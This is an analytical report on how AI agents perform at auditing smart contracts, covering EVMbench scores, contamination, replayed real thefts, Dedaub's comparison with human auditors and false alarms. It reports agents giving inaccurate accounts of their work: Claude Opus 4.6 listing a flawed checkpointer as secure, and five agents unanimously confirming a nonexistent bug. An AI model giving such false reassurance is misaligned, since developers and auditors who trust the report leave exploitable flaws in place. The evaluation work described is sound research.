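All 26 configurations scored above zero on Canto, a repository from a March 2024 contest. The easiest repositories contained familiar mistakes such as missing access control or simple reentrancy. Nearly all configurations failed on some others. In Coinbase's smart wallet, an instruction to remove an owner identified that owner by position in a list. Anyone could copy the signed instruction to another blockchain, where a different owner might hold the same position. Only Claude Opus 4.6 found this flaw. The code of the DeFi protocol Abracadabra had four listed flaws, and only four of the 26 configurations found any of them. None found the one caused by rounding in the wrong direction, the kind of mistake that cost Balancer more than $100 million.

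No configuration found either of the two flaws in Sequence, the subject of an October 2025 contest. Both concerned how the code checks signatures when one call contains others. One let a caller bypass a component called the checkpointer by chaining signatures. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the study, examined this part of the code but listed "Checkpointer and Chained Signatures" as secure in its report.

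EVMbench scored that statement as an ordinary miss, the same as if the model had never opened the file. It would be worse for a client, because a human auditor with limited time might reasonably skip a component that an earlier reviewer had cleared. A benchmark that measures only recall doesn't penalize false reassurance or count how often agents give it.

### Unstable rankings

Peng and colleagues argue that neither their rankings nor the original ones support firm conclusions about which model is best. Gemini 3 Pro came last of 26 in Detect but joint fourth of 15 in Exploit, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came fourth in Detect and tenth in Exploit. This could reflect a real difference between the two skills, because finding flaws requires reading widely and an attack requires a precise sequence of transactions.

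A discrepancy in GPT-5.3-Codex's scores is harder to explain. The model scored 72.2% in Exploit mode in the launch results. Peng and colleagues ran it in the same scaffold on the same 24 flaws at four levels of effort, and its best score was 49.7%, a difference of more than five flaws. They don't explain the gap, but ordinary variation between runs and time limits may each account for part of it. They also reached every model through a reseller, OpenRouter, and acknowledge that such services may not always supply the model they name.

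Their results also allow a comparison between two OpenAI models released two months apart, GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Both ran in Codex CLI at the same four levels of effort:

| Effort | Detect: GPT-5.2 | Detect: GPT-5.3-Codex | Exploit: GPT-5.2 | Exploit: GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24.2% | 27.5% | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Medium | 25.8% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 49.7% |
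| High | 28.3% | 22.5% | 23.6% | 41.4% |
| Extra high | 28.3% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 45.8% |

The newer model found fewer flaws at three of the four settings. The largest difference was at high effort, where it found 27 flaws and the older model found 34. But GPT-5.3-Codex also found seven fewer flaws at medium effort than at low effort, although extra reasoning should help or at least do no harm. If single runs can vary that much, a gap of seven between two models may be due to chance. The figures are weak evidence that the newer model was worse at finding flaws, and no evidence that it was better.

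In Exploit mode, the newer model scored higher at every setting, by 4 to 33 points. An audit firm that upgraded in February because of the high exploit score would have had no reason to expect its detection rate to stay flat or fall.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its answers were in the model's training data. Code4rena publishes its contest reports, and about 36 of EVMbench's 40 repositories come from before August 2025. OpenZeppelin (2026) gives May 2025 as the end of the training data for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. The training data for these models probably included many of the reports that contain the answers. Cutting off the internet stops an agent from looking up a report but doesn't remove what the model has already learned. Some of the benchmark's files contain a marker so that developers can exclude them from future training,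 but this has no effect on reports that were already public.

It isn't clear how much prior exposure to the reports raised the scores. Peng and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of memorisation. The models failed completely on Sequence, one of the few recent contests, as one would expect if they relied on memory. But three contests from 2024, including Coinbase's, had average detection rates of only 4%, and the best model missed more than half of all the flaws, so prior exposure clearly didn't supply most of the answers. A good test would compare old and new contests of similar difficulty, but EVMbench has too few new ones.

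### Twenty-two recent thefts

Peng and colleagues collected 22 real attacks that took place after the release of every model they tested, so that no model could have seen them in training. The latest of these models came out on 19 February 2026. The researchers included only attacks that they could reproduce and that had caused a confirmed loss through a single serious flaw in the contract's logic. They took the cases from BlockSec's archive and another public collection, ClaraHacks.

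They reported detection results for eight configurations. Some runs timed out or could not be graded, so the totals differ:

| Configuration | Incidents found | Share | Recall on EVMbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 65.0% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 13 of 22 | 59.1% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 55.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low | 12 of 22 | 54.5% | 27.5% |
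| GPT-5.3-Codex, extra high | 11 of 22 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 10 of 22 | 45.5% | 21.7% |
| GLM-5 | 9 of 21 | 42.9% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | 6 of 20 | 30.0% | 37.5% |

Seven of the eight did better on the incidents than on the benchmark, which is the opposite of what contamination alone would produce. But the two sets differ in other ways. Each incident has one flaw, while the benchmark averages three per repository. OpenAI noticed that agents sometimes stop after finding a single issue, which lowers their score on a repository with several flaws but not on one with a single flaw. Attackers had also found each of the 22 incident flaws and a way to profit from it, so these flaws may be easier to spot than the average flaw in a contest.

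With so few incidents, the percentages are very imprecise. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true rates that fit a small sample. For an observed share p in a sample of size n, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For Claude Opus 4.6, p is 0.65 and n is 20, which gives (0.746 ± 0.230) / 1.192, or about 43% to 82%. The result is compatible with the model finding any share of such flaws in that range, which includes the benchmark score of 47.5%. The interval assumes that the incidents are a random sample of attacks, which they are not. If the two ungraded incidents counted as misses, Opus 4.6 would have 13 of 22, the same as GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort.

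Small numbers also weaken some of the paper's claims about unstable rankings. Peng and colleagues write that GLM-5 rose from 25th on the benchmark to 7th on the incidents, but they ranked only eight configurations on the incidents. Among those eight, GLM-5 was last on the benchmark and next to last on the incidents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall from second place to last is more substantial, while Opus 4.6 came first on both.

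The incidents varied a lot in difficulty. All or nearly all of the eight configurations found six of them, mostly mistakes inside a single function, such as a multiplication with no check for overflow. Four others were missed by every configuration, and another five were each found by only one. The hard cases tended to involve several contracts, or one protocol's assumptions about another. Together, the configurations found 18 of the 22 flaws, five more than the best one found alone. Pooling the reports of several models would raise recall, but a person would also have to read everything else in those reports, and the study doesn't report how much that was.

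One case shows that a familiar type of flaw can still be hard to find. A contract had a function that an exchange was meant to call mid-trade to collect its payment. The function didn't check who was calling, so anyone could call it and take the tokens. Peng and colleagues list this flaw, missing access control, among the patterns that agents catch reliably. Yet only Opus 4.6 found it. GLM-5 instead reported other problems, including supposedly reversed balance checks, and EVMbench's scoring didn't penalize it for those reports.

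### No profitable attack in 110 attempts

Peng and colleagues also asked five agents to carry out each of the 22 attacks. An agent received a private copy of the blockchain as it stood one block before the real theft, and had up to six hours. It succeeded if its transactions left the attacker with a net profit. None of the 110 attempts succeeded. The agents spent most of their time reading source code and querying the blockchain without settling on a plan. Some gave up after several failed transactions, and others could not put together the necessary series of loans, permissions and trades.

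BlockSec's co-founder Yajin Zhou, one of the paper's three authors, contrasted this zero with EVMbench's 72% in a post on X quoted in The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026). The two tests differed in their setup as well as in the age of the flaws. EVMbench's attacks take place on a clean, simplified blockchain, while Zhou and his co-authors used the full state of a live one and required the agent to obtain the tokens it needed. They acknowledge that their test was stricter. On EVMbench's tasks, their best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 61.1%.

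They also say the zero directly contradicts the makers' conclusion that finding a flaw is the main obstacle and exploiting it is comparatively easy. The makers based that conclusion on an experiment in which GPT-5.2 scored 62.5% in Exploit mode without hints, 76.4% when told which mechanism was broken, and 95.8% with further hints about the grading. Peng and colleagues gave no hints, so their agents had to find each flaw as well as exploit it, and a failure doesn't show which step went wrong. But three of the five models had found more than half of the same flaws when asked for a report, so something other than discovery must have stopped them in many cases.

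The zero doesn't show a general limit on what agents could do, even at the time. Agents had already carried out profitable attacks on copies of real contracts in SCONE-bench, the test by Xiao and colleagues. The 110 attempts also reuse the same 22 incidents. It would not be very surprising for a single agent with a true success rate as high as 13% to fail on all 22.

The result matters for auditing mainly because when an agent can name a flaw but can't trigger it, a person has to decide whether the flaw is real. Peng and colleagues recommend having agents scan for common mistakes before human auditors begin, and leaving protocol-specific questions to the humans. The advice is sensible, but the study didn't test human auditors or this combined process.

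### Four listed flaws that may not exist

OpenZeppelin looked for errors in the benchmark's ground truth. Its researchers checked only the part that came from audits after August 2025, where memorisation was least likely. They found four listed flaws, all rated high and all in Tempo's code, that they consider invalid because the attack described would not work.

One of them concerns a contract for streaming payments. A customer deposits money and signs vouchers, each giving the total owed so far, and the contract pays out against them. Suppose the deposit is 100 coins, the contract has already paid out 60, and someone closes the account with an old voucher for 50. The contract subtracts 60 from 50 to work out what it still owes. According to the benchmark, the result wraps round to an enormous positive number, which an attacker can use to take the deposit.

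Older versions of Solidity did behave like that, but this contract requires version 0.8.20 or a later 0.8 release, which checks every subtraction by default. If a result would fall below zero, the whole transaction fails and no money moves. The same check protects the calculation of the customer's refund, for example when someone presents a voucher for 120 coins against a deposit of 100. An agent with outdated knowledge of Solidity would therefore gain a point for reporting the supposed flaw, and an agent that knew about the check would miss that point by not reporting it.

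OpenZeppelin's other three objections are similar. The benchmark lists a reentrancy flaw in a pool, but every nested withdrawal still reduces the caller's balance, and the whole transaction fails if the total exceeds that balance. It also lists a flaw that would let someone reuse a signed voucher on another blockchain, but the signature covers the chain's identity. The third listed flaw would let a trader cancel an order twice and get two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the owner's name from the order, so the second fails.

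These arguments are fairly persuasive because they are specific and easy to check against the code. OpenZeppelin adds that four invalid entries are enough to reorder a leaderboard. If all four are invalid, removing them changes Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57 out of 120 (47.5%) to 57 out of 116 (49.1%) if it reported none of them, or to 53 out of 116 (45.7%) if it reported them all. This makes little difference to the overall results, but 11 of the 26 configurations found between 30 and 35 flaws, and their order could easily change.

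OpenZeppelin attributes the errors to the uneven quality of public data and warns against relying on contest findings alone. Its four examples are weak evidence for this, because they come from the Tempo reviews, and Yukseloglu says the benchmark's custom tasks used unreleased contracts. Contest findings have at least been checked by a judge, and rival reviewers have often disputed them. New, unpublished code avoids contamination, but fewer people have checked the answers. OpenZeppelin didn't review the older contests that make up most of the benchmark, so their error rate is unknown.

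OpenAI says it relied on Paradigm's expertise and on automated agents to check the tasks, and that it made sure the flaws in Patch mode were exploitable. Neither company appears to have replied publicly to OpenZeppelin, but the list of flaws has changed. The paper listed 120 at launch, as TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* reported. By July 2026 OpenAI's page listed 117, and GPT-5.3-Codex's exploit score had fallen from 72.2% to 71.0%.

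The new score is consistent with removing one flaw that the model had fully exploited, since 72.2% on 24 flaws is 17.33 points, and 16.33 points out of 23 is 71.0%. OpenAI doesn't say which three flaws it removed or why, so it's unclear whether any are among the four that OpenZeppelin rejected. Nethermind was still using the list of 120 in April.

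## Eight professional audits repeated by AI agents

EVMbench ranks models against each other but doesn't show how they compare with the auditors a developer might hire instead, because its answers come from contests with many reviewers and it never scores a human team on the same code. An audit firm can make that comparison more directly by giving agents code its own staff have already audited.

Early models did badly compared with professionals. Trail of Bits' *Codex (and GPT-4) can’t beat humans on smart contract audits* (2023) describes a four-month pilot in which the firm's auditors, developers and machine-learning specialists tried to build Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, into their work. They concluded that Codex and GPT-4 couldn't beat human auditors. The audit firm Dedaub published a much more recent comparison on 27 November 2026. In *AI Smart Contract Audit*, Mansouri concludes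 that agents still can't do the job alone, but that the best of them now find a large share of what a paid team finds.

### How Dedaub set up the comparison

Dedaub chose eight audits it had already completed. Six covered Solidity code, one covered code in Move, a language used on the Sui blockchain, and one covered code for TON, a blockchain associated with the messaging app Telegram. The code in scope ranged from a few hundred lines to more than 12,000, and each audit had taken two to four auditors between 4 and 30 working days. The reports listed 61 serious bugs, of which 8 were critical, 14 high and 39 medium in severity.

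The agents received the code without the reports or any hints. In the simplest setup, a flagship model got one short prompt asking it to audit the code. Lightweight tools added checklists, or ran security scanners and had a model sort the results. The most elaborate setups were Dedaub's own pipelines, which map the protocol, search for flaws in parallel and try to prove each one before reporting it. Mansouri calls these pipelines "audit factories".

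An AI matcher compared every finding with the items in the human report. Dedaub's staff then went through each agent's ten most severe findings per audit and manually reviewed anything rated medium or above. A real bug that the auditors had missed could therefore count as a discovery, unlike on EVMbench.

Errors by the matcher probably had little effect on the results. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) tested a similar AI judge on publicly catalogued software flaws. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 findings, and in the other two it rejected a match that the annotators accepted. In Dedaub's procedure, a person would normally have looked at a serious finding that the matcher wrongly rejected.

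### What the agents found and missed

Dedaub ran the test in June 2026 and again in the autumn, about four months later, with newer models. The first four rows of the table cover the six Solidity audits, which contained 22 serious bugs:

| Measure | June | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all setups | 23% | 45% |
| Plain model with one prompt | 23% | 45% |
| Best purpose-built agent | 40% | 60% |
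| All agents together | 59% | 73% |
| Move audit, bugs found by the agents | 3 of 28 | 9 of 28 |

In the autumn, the median setup found 10 of the 22 Solidity bugs, and 16 were found by at least one agent. Before showing the results at a conference in Mumbai, Mansouri asked the audience to guess what share of the bugs the agents had found, and most people said about half.

Pooling helps because different models find different issues. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports an extreme case from ordinary open-source software. The company Echo ran three models in the same scaffold and found 121 distinct potential issues. Only one was reported by all three models, and 100 came from a single model. Dedaub's agents overlapped more, since the median setup alone found 10 of the 16 bugs in their pooled results.

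Across all eight audits, the agents together found 32 of the 61 serious bugs, or 52%. They found 6 of the 8 critical bugs, 11 of the 14 high-severity bugs and 15 of the 39 medium-severity bugs. According to Mansouri, the agents catch obvious bugs but miss subtle ones, and the medium-severity bugs they miss tend to involve business logic, accounting and the protocol's own specification.

In an accounting bug, for example, a lending pool might price its shares by dividing its total assets by the number of shares, but leave out of the total the interest that borrowers still owe. People who withdraw early then get slightly too little, and those who stay get the difference. Nothing crashes and every permission check works, so a reviewer will notice the bug only by working out what the total should include.

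If agents miss such bugs because the rules are unstated, better documentation should help. Nethermind's *Piloting Continuous AI-Augmented Security on Lido Core* describes a trial on already audited code from Lido, a protocol that lets people earn rewards on their Ethereum coins while keeping a tradable token. Several agents reviewed the code twice, first with Lido's original documentation and then with a version restructured for agents. Coverage, measured as a share of the issues found in the trial rather than of all the flaws in the code, rose from 67% to 83% in one part of the code and from 44% to 78% in another. Nethermind sells the agents, so it has an interest in the results. Still, the code was the same in both runs, so the increase is some evidence that agents miss bugs partly because they aren't told what the protocol should do.

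Severity may not fully explain Dedaub's pattern, because the Move audit strongly affects the totals. It contained 28 of the 61 serious bugs, and the agents missed 19 of those 28. Subtracting the Solidity and Move figures from the totals leaves 11 serious bugs in the TON audit, of which the agents found 7. Without the Move audit, the agents found 23 of 33 serious bugs, or 70%.

The agents missed five critical or high bugs across all eight audits, so at least 14 of the 19 bugs they missed in Move were medium, more than half of the 24 medium bugs that no agent found. Medium bugs may be harder for agents, or this project may have been hard for them and happened to contain many medium bugs. The published totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

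### The change between June and the autumn

The improvement over four months was large and appeared in every measure. Dedaub used the same eight audits both times, so the second test was no easier than the first unless the newer models had seen some of the audits in training. That may have happened if any of the eight were among the audit reports Dedaub publishes on its website.

The exact size of the gain is uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is 27% to 65% for 10 bugs out of 22, and 10% to 43% for 5 out of 22. Bugs within one project also tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. Dedaub ran each agent only once, so it couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

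Mansouri reports that single prompts to the newer flagship models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, beat the pipelines that Dedaub had tested in June, and he attributes most of the gain to the models. But the margin was about one bug out of 22 (45% against 40%), so it's safer to say that single prompts to the newer models had caught up with the pipelines.

Whether the gap between plain models and purpose-built agents is closing, as he claims, depends on how it is measured. The best agent found 1.7 times as many bugs as a plain model in June and 1.3 times as many in the autumn. In percentage points, its lead fell only from 17 to 15, a change equal to less than half a bug. The autumn lead may also be inflated, because Dedaub had re-run its heaviest pipeline, which scored highest, on only four of the six Solidity audits. If those four were easier than the other two, part of the pipeline's 60%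 is due to the choice of audits.

Others have had mixed results from adding structure around a model. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, collected 83 audit "skills", reusable packages of knowledge and instructions that a user can add to an agent, much like the checklists in Dedaub's lighter setups. They tested the skills on EVMbench with seven combinations of agent and model. The effects varied by combination, so a checklist that helps one model may do little for another, or for the same model's successor.

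The agents improved from 3 bugs to 9 on the Move code, but still missed two-thirds of the serious ones. Mansouri takes this improvement as a sign that developers have trained newer models on more code in less common languages. Mansouri may be right, but the median on Solidity also doubled, so a general improvement might explain much of the change, and one audit is not much evidence about a language.

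### Cost per line

A single prompt to a flagship model cost about $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines of code. The heaviest pipeline cost about $756 for the same amount of code, or 34 to 58 times as much.

On the Solidity audits, the extra spending raised recall by about 15 percentage points, or about three more bugs out of 22. A developer could instead spend that money on dozens of single prompts, perhaps to several different models, and pool the reports. This might work well, since the median setup found 45% of the bugs and all the agents together found 73%. But much of that gain may have come from differences between the setups, so repeated runs of one model might add less.

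Both prices are small compared with the human effort an audit takes and the losses a bug like Balancer's can cause. Each of the eight audits required somewhere between 8 person-days of skilled work (two auditors for four days) and 120 (four auditors for 30 days).

These prices cover only the model's use, though, and someone has to check the findings. Echo's three models produced 446 findings, which the researchers cut to 121 by removing repeats, false positives and other invalid reports. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) warns of "drowning in confident-sounding noise" and adds that an agent's polished write-up makes a finding easy to trust, especially when it comes with a working demonstration. Pooling a dozen reports multiplies the checking, and one day of a professional's time could easily cost more than the whole pipeline.

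### Seventy-seven known bugs

The agents also found 16 serious bugs that Dedaub's auditors had missed, 2 of them high and 14 medium. Adding these to the original 61 gives 77 known serious bugs:

| Severity | Known bugs | Found by the auditors | Found by at least one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| High | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| Medium | 53 | 39 | 29 |
| Total | 77 | 61 (79%) | 48 (62%) |

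On high-severity bugs the two sides were almost level. Most of the auditors' lead came from medium bugs.

These percentages don't give a clean comparison between agents and auditors. The agents' column pools every setup that Dedaub tried, while the auditors' column has one team per project. A developer who ran one agent would have found far fewer than 48. On the other hand, the auditors got credit for everything in their reports, while Dedaub looked for new bugs only among each agent's ten most severe findings, so the table leaves out any real new bugs ranked below tenth. Dedaub's staff also decided which of the extra findings were real and whether their severity was medium or low, which meant judging what their own firm's past audits had missed.

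Both figures are too high as estimates of recall, because a bug that everyone missed isn't among the 77. Scoring each side only on the bugs the other side found reduces this problem. The agents found 32 of the auditors' 61, or 52%. The auditors found 32 of the agents' 48, or 67%. By this measure the auditors still did better, but a third of the serious bugs the agents found were not in the auditors' reports.

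The same numbers give a rough estimate of how many bugs there were altogether. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping twice and seeing how many animals turn up both times. If the two searches are independent, the total is about

61 × 48 / 32 = 91.5

which would mean that 14 or 15 serious bugs escaped both the auditors and the agents. The searches were surely not independent, because a bug that is obvious to a person is often obvious to a model too. That kind of overlap makes the estimate too low. The true number of undiscovered bugs was therefore probably higher, and both sides' true recall lower than 67% and 52%.

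Mansouri also reports that, on average, a single agent's ten most severe findings in an audit included 4.5 bugs from the human report and about 1.1 new serious ones. Over eight audits, a typical agent therefore found about nine of the 16 new bugs that the auditors had overlooked. The 4.5 must include many minor issues or repeats, because all the agents together matched only four serious bugs per audit.

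The agents had rated the rest of their top ten as low-severity or informational. Taken literally, this means that no false alarm in the top ten was rated medium or above. In other tests, a large share of the agents' serious findings have been wrong, so it seems more likely that the summary simplifies the results than that Dedaub's agents made no such mistakes.

### Whether an agent can audit alone

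Mansouri's answer is "no, not on their own". He thinks AI can already do a lot in bug bounties, but that an audit, where the goal is to find as many bugs as possible in one protocol, still needs people.

His data support this for the models he tested. A developer who relied on the median setup would have launched the six Solidity projects with 12 of the 22 serious bugs the auditors found still in the code. Even a developer who ran every setup on all eight projects and recognised every valid finding would have missed three high-severity bugs and two critical ones, and a single critical bug can be enough to drain a protocol's funds.

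The study's limitations don't weaken this conclusion much. Checking only the top ten findings probably hid some new bugs, but it doesn't explain why the agents missed known critical ones. The sample is so small that a single bug changes the overall percentage by more than a point and a half, but the median setup was 12 bugs short on Solidity alone. Running each agent only once is a more serious limitation, because a second run might have found some of the bugs the first one missed, though it is unknown how many.

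Dedaub sells audits, so it benefits if clients believe they still need human auditors. It also chose the eight projects and built the pipelines that did best. Its openness about the 16 missed bugs counts in its favour, because an audit firm gains little from announcing that it overlooked two high-severity flaws. An outside group would still need to repeat the test before anyone could treat the exact percentages as settled.

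If an audit has to find every serious bug, as Mansouri's standard requires, his colleagues' audits failed too. It is more useful to compare the agent with what a developer would otherwise do. A well-funded protocol that can hire Dedaub would save money by replacing the auditors with an agent, but more critical bugs would remain. For a small project that can't afford an audit, a $20 prompt that finds nearly half of the serious bugs is much better than nothing, provided the developer doesn't take a short report to mean that the code is safe.

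Dedaub also did not test people and agents working together. It had carried out all eight audits before its staff began using AI, so the study compares auditors without AI to agents working alone. Few leading firms still audit without AI. Dedaub's auditors now use it, and Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes how Trail of Bits had agents build custom analysis tools for six months before an audit. Adding the agents' valid findings to the old reports would have raised the total number of serious bugs by 26%, from 61 to 77. Auditors and agents working together might find more than that if the auditors directed the agents to the right places, or fewer if checking the agents' reports took time away from reading the code.

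### Other comparisons with human audits

A year earlier, Nethermind (2025) had published a similar but less detailed comparison, for which it ran its own tool, AuditAgent, after its staff had finished 29 manual audits. The projects were small, averaging 725 lines. AuditAgent matched 30% of all the auditors' findings, 42% of the critical ones and 43% of the high-severity ones, and it was weak on business logic. The agents in Dedaub's study also did worse on less severe bugs and on business logic, and this agreement makes it less likely that the pattern came only from the Move audit. The recall figures aren't comparable, because Nethermind counted findings of every severity and tested only one tool.

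In February 2026, the contest platform Sherlock, which also sells an AI auditor, compared its product with two general models. Sherlock's *Web3 Audit Benchmark* used the code of Flayer, a protocol for trading digital collectibles, which had been through a public contest in September 2024. An outside security researcher judged every finding:

| System | Findings | Valid | Rated high or medium, without repeats |
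|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock AI v2.2 | 38 | 21 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 1 | 1 |

Sherlock concludes that a staged workflow beats a single prompt, but the test favoured its product. The prompt set a range of 8 to 20 findings for the general models, so even a perfect report from either would have had fewer valid findings than Sherlock's 21. It also excluded several kinds of generic warning, while Sherlock's system ran its normal process. The judge marked Claude's findings invalid when they lacked a concrete mechanism, but some of these could have been real bugs described too briefly.

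Sherlock acknowledges that ChatGPT and Claude might have seen the contest's results in training, but doesn't raise the same possibility for its own system. More importantly, it never compares what any of the three found with what the contest's human reviewers found, so the 21 valid findings could be most of the serious flaws in the code or a small part of them. The test therefore provides some evidence about precision but almost none about whether AI can replace auditors, even though it used professionally reviewed code.

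Nethermind quotes a member of Lido's audit committee who called the agents' validated findings "comparable in quality to those identified by experienced human auditors". The agents had found only medium- and low-severity issues, in code that several firms had already reviewed. Human auditors had also removed the noise before Lido saw the results, so the remark applies only to the findings they kept.

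A larger test might settle some of the questions that Dedaub's leaves open. On 1 December 2026, Nethermind published a comparison of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of xAI's Grok on 12 audited codebases. These contain 248 verified flaws, about four times as many as in Dedaub's eight audits, so one flaw changes a model's score by only 0.4 points. Nethermind sells both audits and an AI auditor, as do Dedaub's other competitors that run such tests. No group without a product to sell has yet published a blind comparison with professional audits on this scale.

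## False alarms in live contests and in sound code

Few groups that test AI auditors measure precision, because doing so requires someone to check every finding that isn't on the list of known flaws. In March 2026, a company that sells AI audits checked 93 findings by a leading model and rejected them all. The same month, a nonprofit ran an AI tool on a contract that human auditors had found sound, and the tool proposed a repair that would have made the contract worse.

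### Ninety-three findings in three live contests

Cecuro, a San Francisco company, ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6, without custom tools or specialised prompts, on code from three live contests on Sherlock and Code4rena. According to Cecuro's *Five AI Agents Unanimously Confirmed a Security Vulnerability* (2026), five agents made 93 findings in Solidity and Move code, none of which was a real flaw.

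The agents' top-ranked finding concerned a borrow cap, a limit on how much customers can owe in total. The contract compared a running total of debt with the cap. The agents reported that the contract used an out-of-date figure for existing debt, which would make the total grow too large over time. This finding passed four rounds of automated self-review, and all five agents confirmed it with high confidence. When the researchers gave the model one arithmetic counterargument, it immediately agreed that the finding was wrong.

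Suppose a customer owed 1,000 coins when the contract last updated its total, and has since accrued 50 in interest. She borrows another 10, so she now owes 1,060. The contract subtracts the old 1,000 from this and adds the difference, 60, to the total. An agent may flag the total as 50 too high because she borrowed only 10. But the total did not yet include the interest, so adding 60 is correct. If a developer changed the contract to add only 10, the total would be too low and customers could borrow more than the cap allows.

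Cecuro says the agents nearly always read the code accurately but made mistakes in reasoning about it. In one finding, an agent claimed that some of a transaction's changes survive when Solidity cancels it, which is impossible on Ethereum. In another, an agent reported missing access control on a function that, according to the documentation, anyone could call.

Cecuro sells a competing product, and its own team decided which findings were valid. It has published its data so that others can check. The press release omits how many real flaws the contests' human reviewers found, and if there were few, even a good auditor would have had little to report. In *The triage is the product*, Baxevanis (2026) says that when the Ethereum Foundation's security team runs agents on mature, heavily audited code, almost none of the agents' findings prove valid when checked.

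The same model had found 57 of the 120 flaws in EVMbench (47.5%) when Peng and colleagues tested it. Cecuro attributes the contrast to benchmarks letting an agent try an attack and see whether the money moves. This applies to the exploit scores Cecuro quotes, but not to EVMbench's Detect mode, where the agent gets no feedback on whether it is right. A simpler explanation is that false alarms don't lower a Detect score, so a model can score 47.5% even if most of its reports are false.

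After one of the audits, the model wrote a detailed explanation of why each of its 12 findings was wrong. Cecuro concludes that the model had the necessary knowledge but hadn't applied it. However, language models often back down when challenged, and might rebut a correct finding just as fluently. The researchers couldn't rule this out because they had no valid findings to challenge in the same way.

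### Why five votes can be worth no more than one

Suppose that one candidate finding in ten is real, and that an agent reviewing the candidates confirms 90% of the real ones and 30% of the false ones. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a confirmation on the odds that a finding is real:

odds after = odds before × (chance of confirming a real finding / chance of confirming a false one)

The odds start at 1 to 9. One confirmation multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, which gives 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. If five agents made their judgements independently, five confirmations would multiply the starting odds by 3⁵ = 243, which gives 27 to 1, or about 96%.

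Copies of one model aren't independent, because they have the same training and tend to share the same misconceptions. Suppose a fifth of the false findings rest on a misconception that makes every copy confirm them, and each copy confirms 12.5% of the other false findings by chance. A single agent still confirms 30% of false findings, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But all five agents confirm about 20% of the false findings and 0.9⁵ = 59% of the real ones. Their agreement raises the odds that a finding is real by a factor of 0.59 / 0.20 = 2.95, so the probability is again about 25%. Five confirmations are therefore no stronger evidence than one, and a rule that required all five would also discard 41% of the real findings.

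These numbers are invented, but Cecuro's borrow-cap finding fits the pattern. Repeating a review removes errors that vary from run to run but leaves those that every copy makes.

A different model is more likely than a second copy of the same model to make different mistakes. The internet company Cloudflare recommends using one model to discover flaws and another to validate them. In the test by Echo described earlier, three models agreed on only one of 121 potential issues, so a flaw reported independently by all three would have been more informative than agreement among copies. Models from different companies can still share misconceptions because they learn from much of the same public material.

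Some developers check a model's findings with conventional programs instead of other models. XBOW, an AI system that tests software by attacking it, reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a large bug-bounty platform. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, credits its success to this kind of checking.

### A harmful repair for the Serai contract

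Serai is a planned exchange for trading between Ethereum, Bitcoin and Monero. MAGIC Grants, a nonprofit that supports cryptocurrency projects, paid Trail of Bits to review Serai's Ethereum contract in April 2025. The review took three engineer-weeks. MAGIC Grants' *Serai Ethereum Smart Contract Audited by Trail of Bits* (2025) reports that it found no issues of low severity or higher. Trail of Bits' *Serai DEX* (2025) lists two informational findings, one about disabled validation of untrusted input and one about public key checks that were not explicit.

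In March 2026, MAGIC Grants ran an AI auditing tool on the contract. The tool reported a bug that didn't exist, and its suggested fix would have introduced a real one.

In an invented example, a contract pays 50 customers in one transaction and deliberately continues if a payment fails, so that one customer who refuses payment cannot stop the other 49 from being paid. Ignoring a failed payment is a common mistake elsewhere, so a tool that misses the developer's reason may report it here and suggest cancelling the whole transaction instead. That change would let a single customer block all the payments.

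A clean human audit doesn't prove that a contract has no flaws, as Balancer's history shows. But someone can check a specific claimed bug without knowing whether the rest of the code is sound. The case is more useful as a warning about repairs than as evidence of how often tools suggest bad ones. EVMbench's Patch mode doesn't measure that frequency either, because it tests whether agents can repair existing flaws, not whether they recognise when no repair is needed.

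A repair changes code that auditors have already reviewed, so the old audit no longer fully covers it. A developer who applies an AI tool's suggestions just before launch may be deploying unaudited changes.

### Checking time and ignored warnings

Someone catches most false alarms before they lead to a bad repair. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes an estimate that each report takes two to eight hours of a maintainer's time. At that rate, Cecuro's 93 findings would take 186 to 744 hours to check, or 23 to 93 working days. An experienced contract auditor could probably dismiss many of them much faster, but wouldn't know beforehand which ones.

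People who keep getting false alarms may also stop using the tool. Carlos, writing for the audit firm Zealynx Security, describes a developer who gets 200 findings, discovers that 195 are noise and doesn't run the tool the next time. The five real findings were presumably useful, but the developer misses any that a second scan would have produced.

Quantstamp's *The Exploit Race* points out that developers notice false alarms immediately, while a missed flaw stays invisible until someone steals the money. This gives companies a reason to make their tools flag less, even when that lowers recall, since customers will complain about false alarms but may never learn of the missed flaws.

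### AI-written reports on bounty platforms

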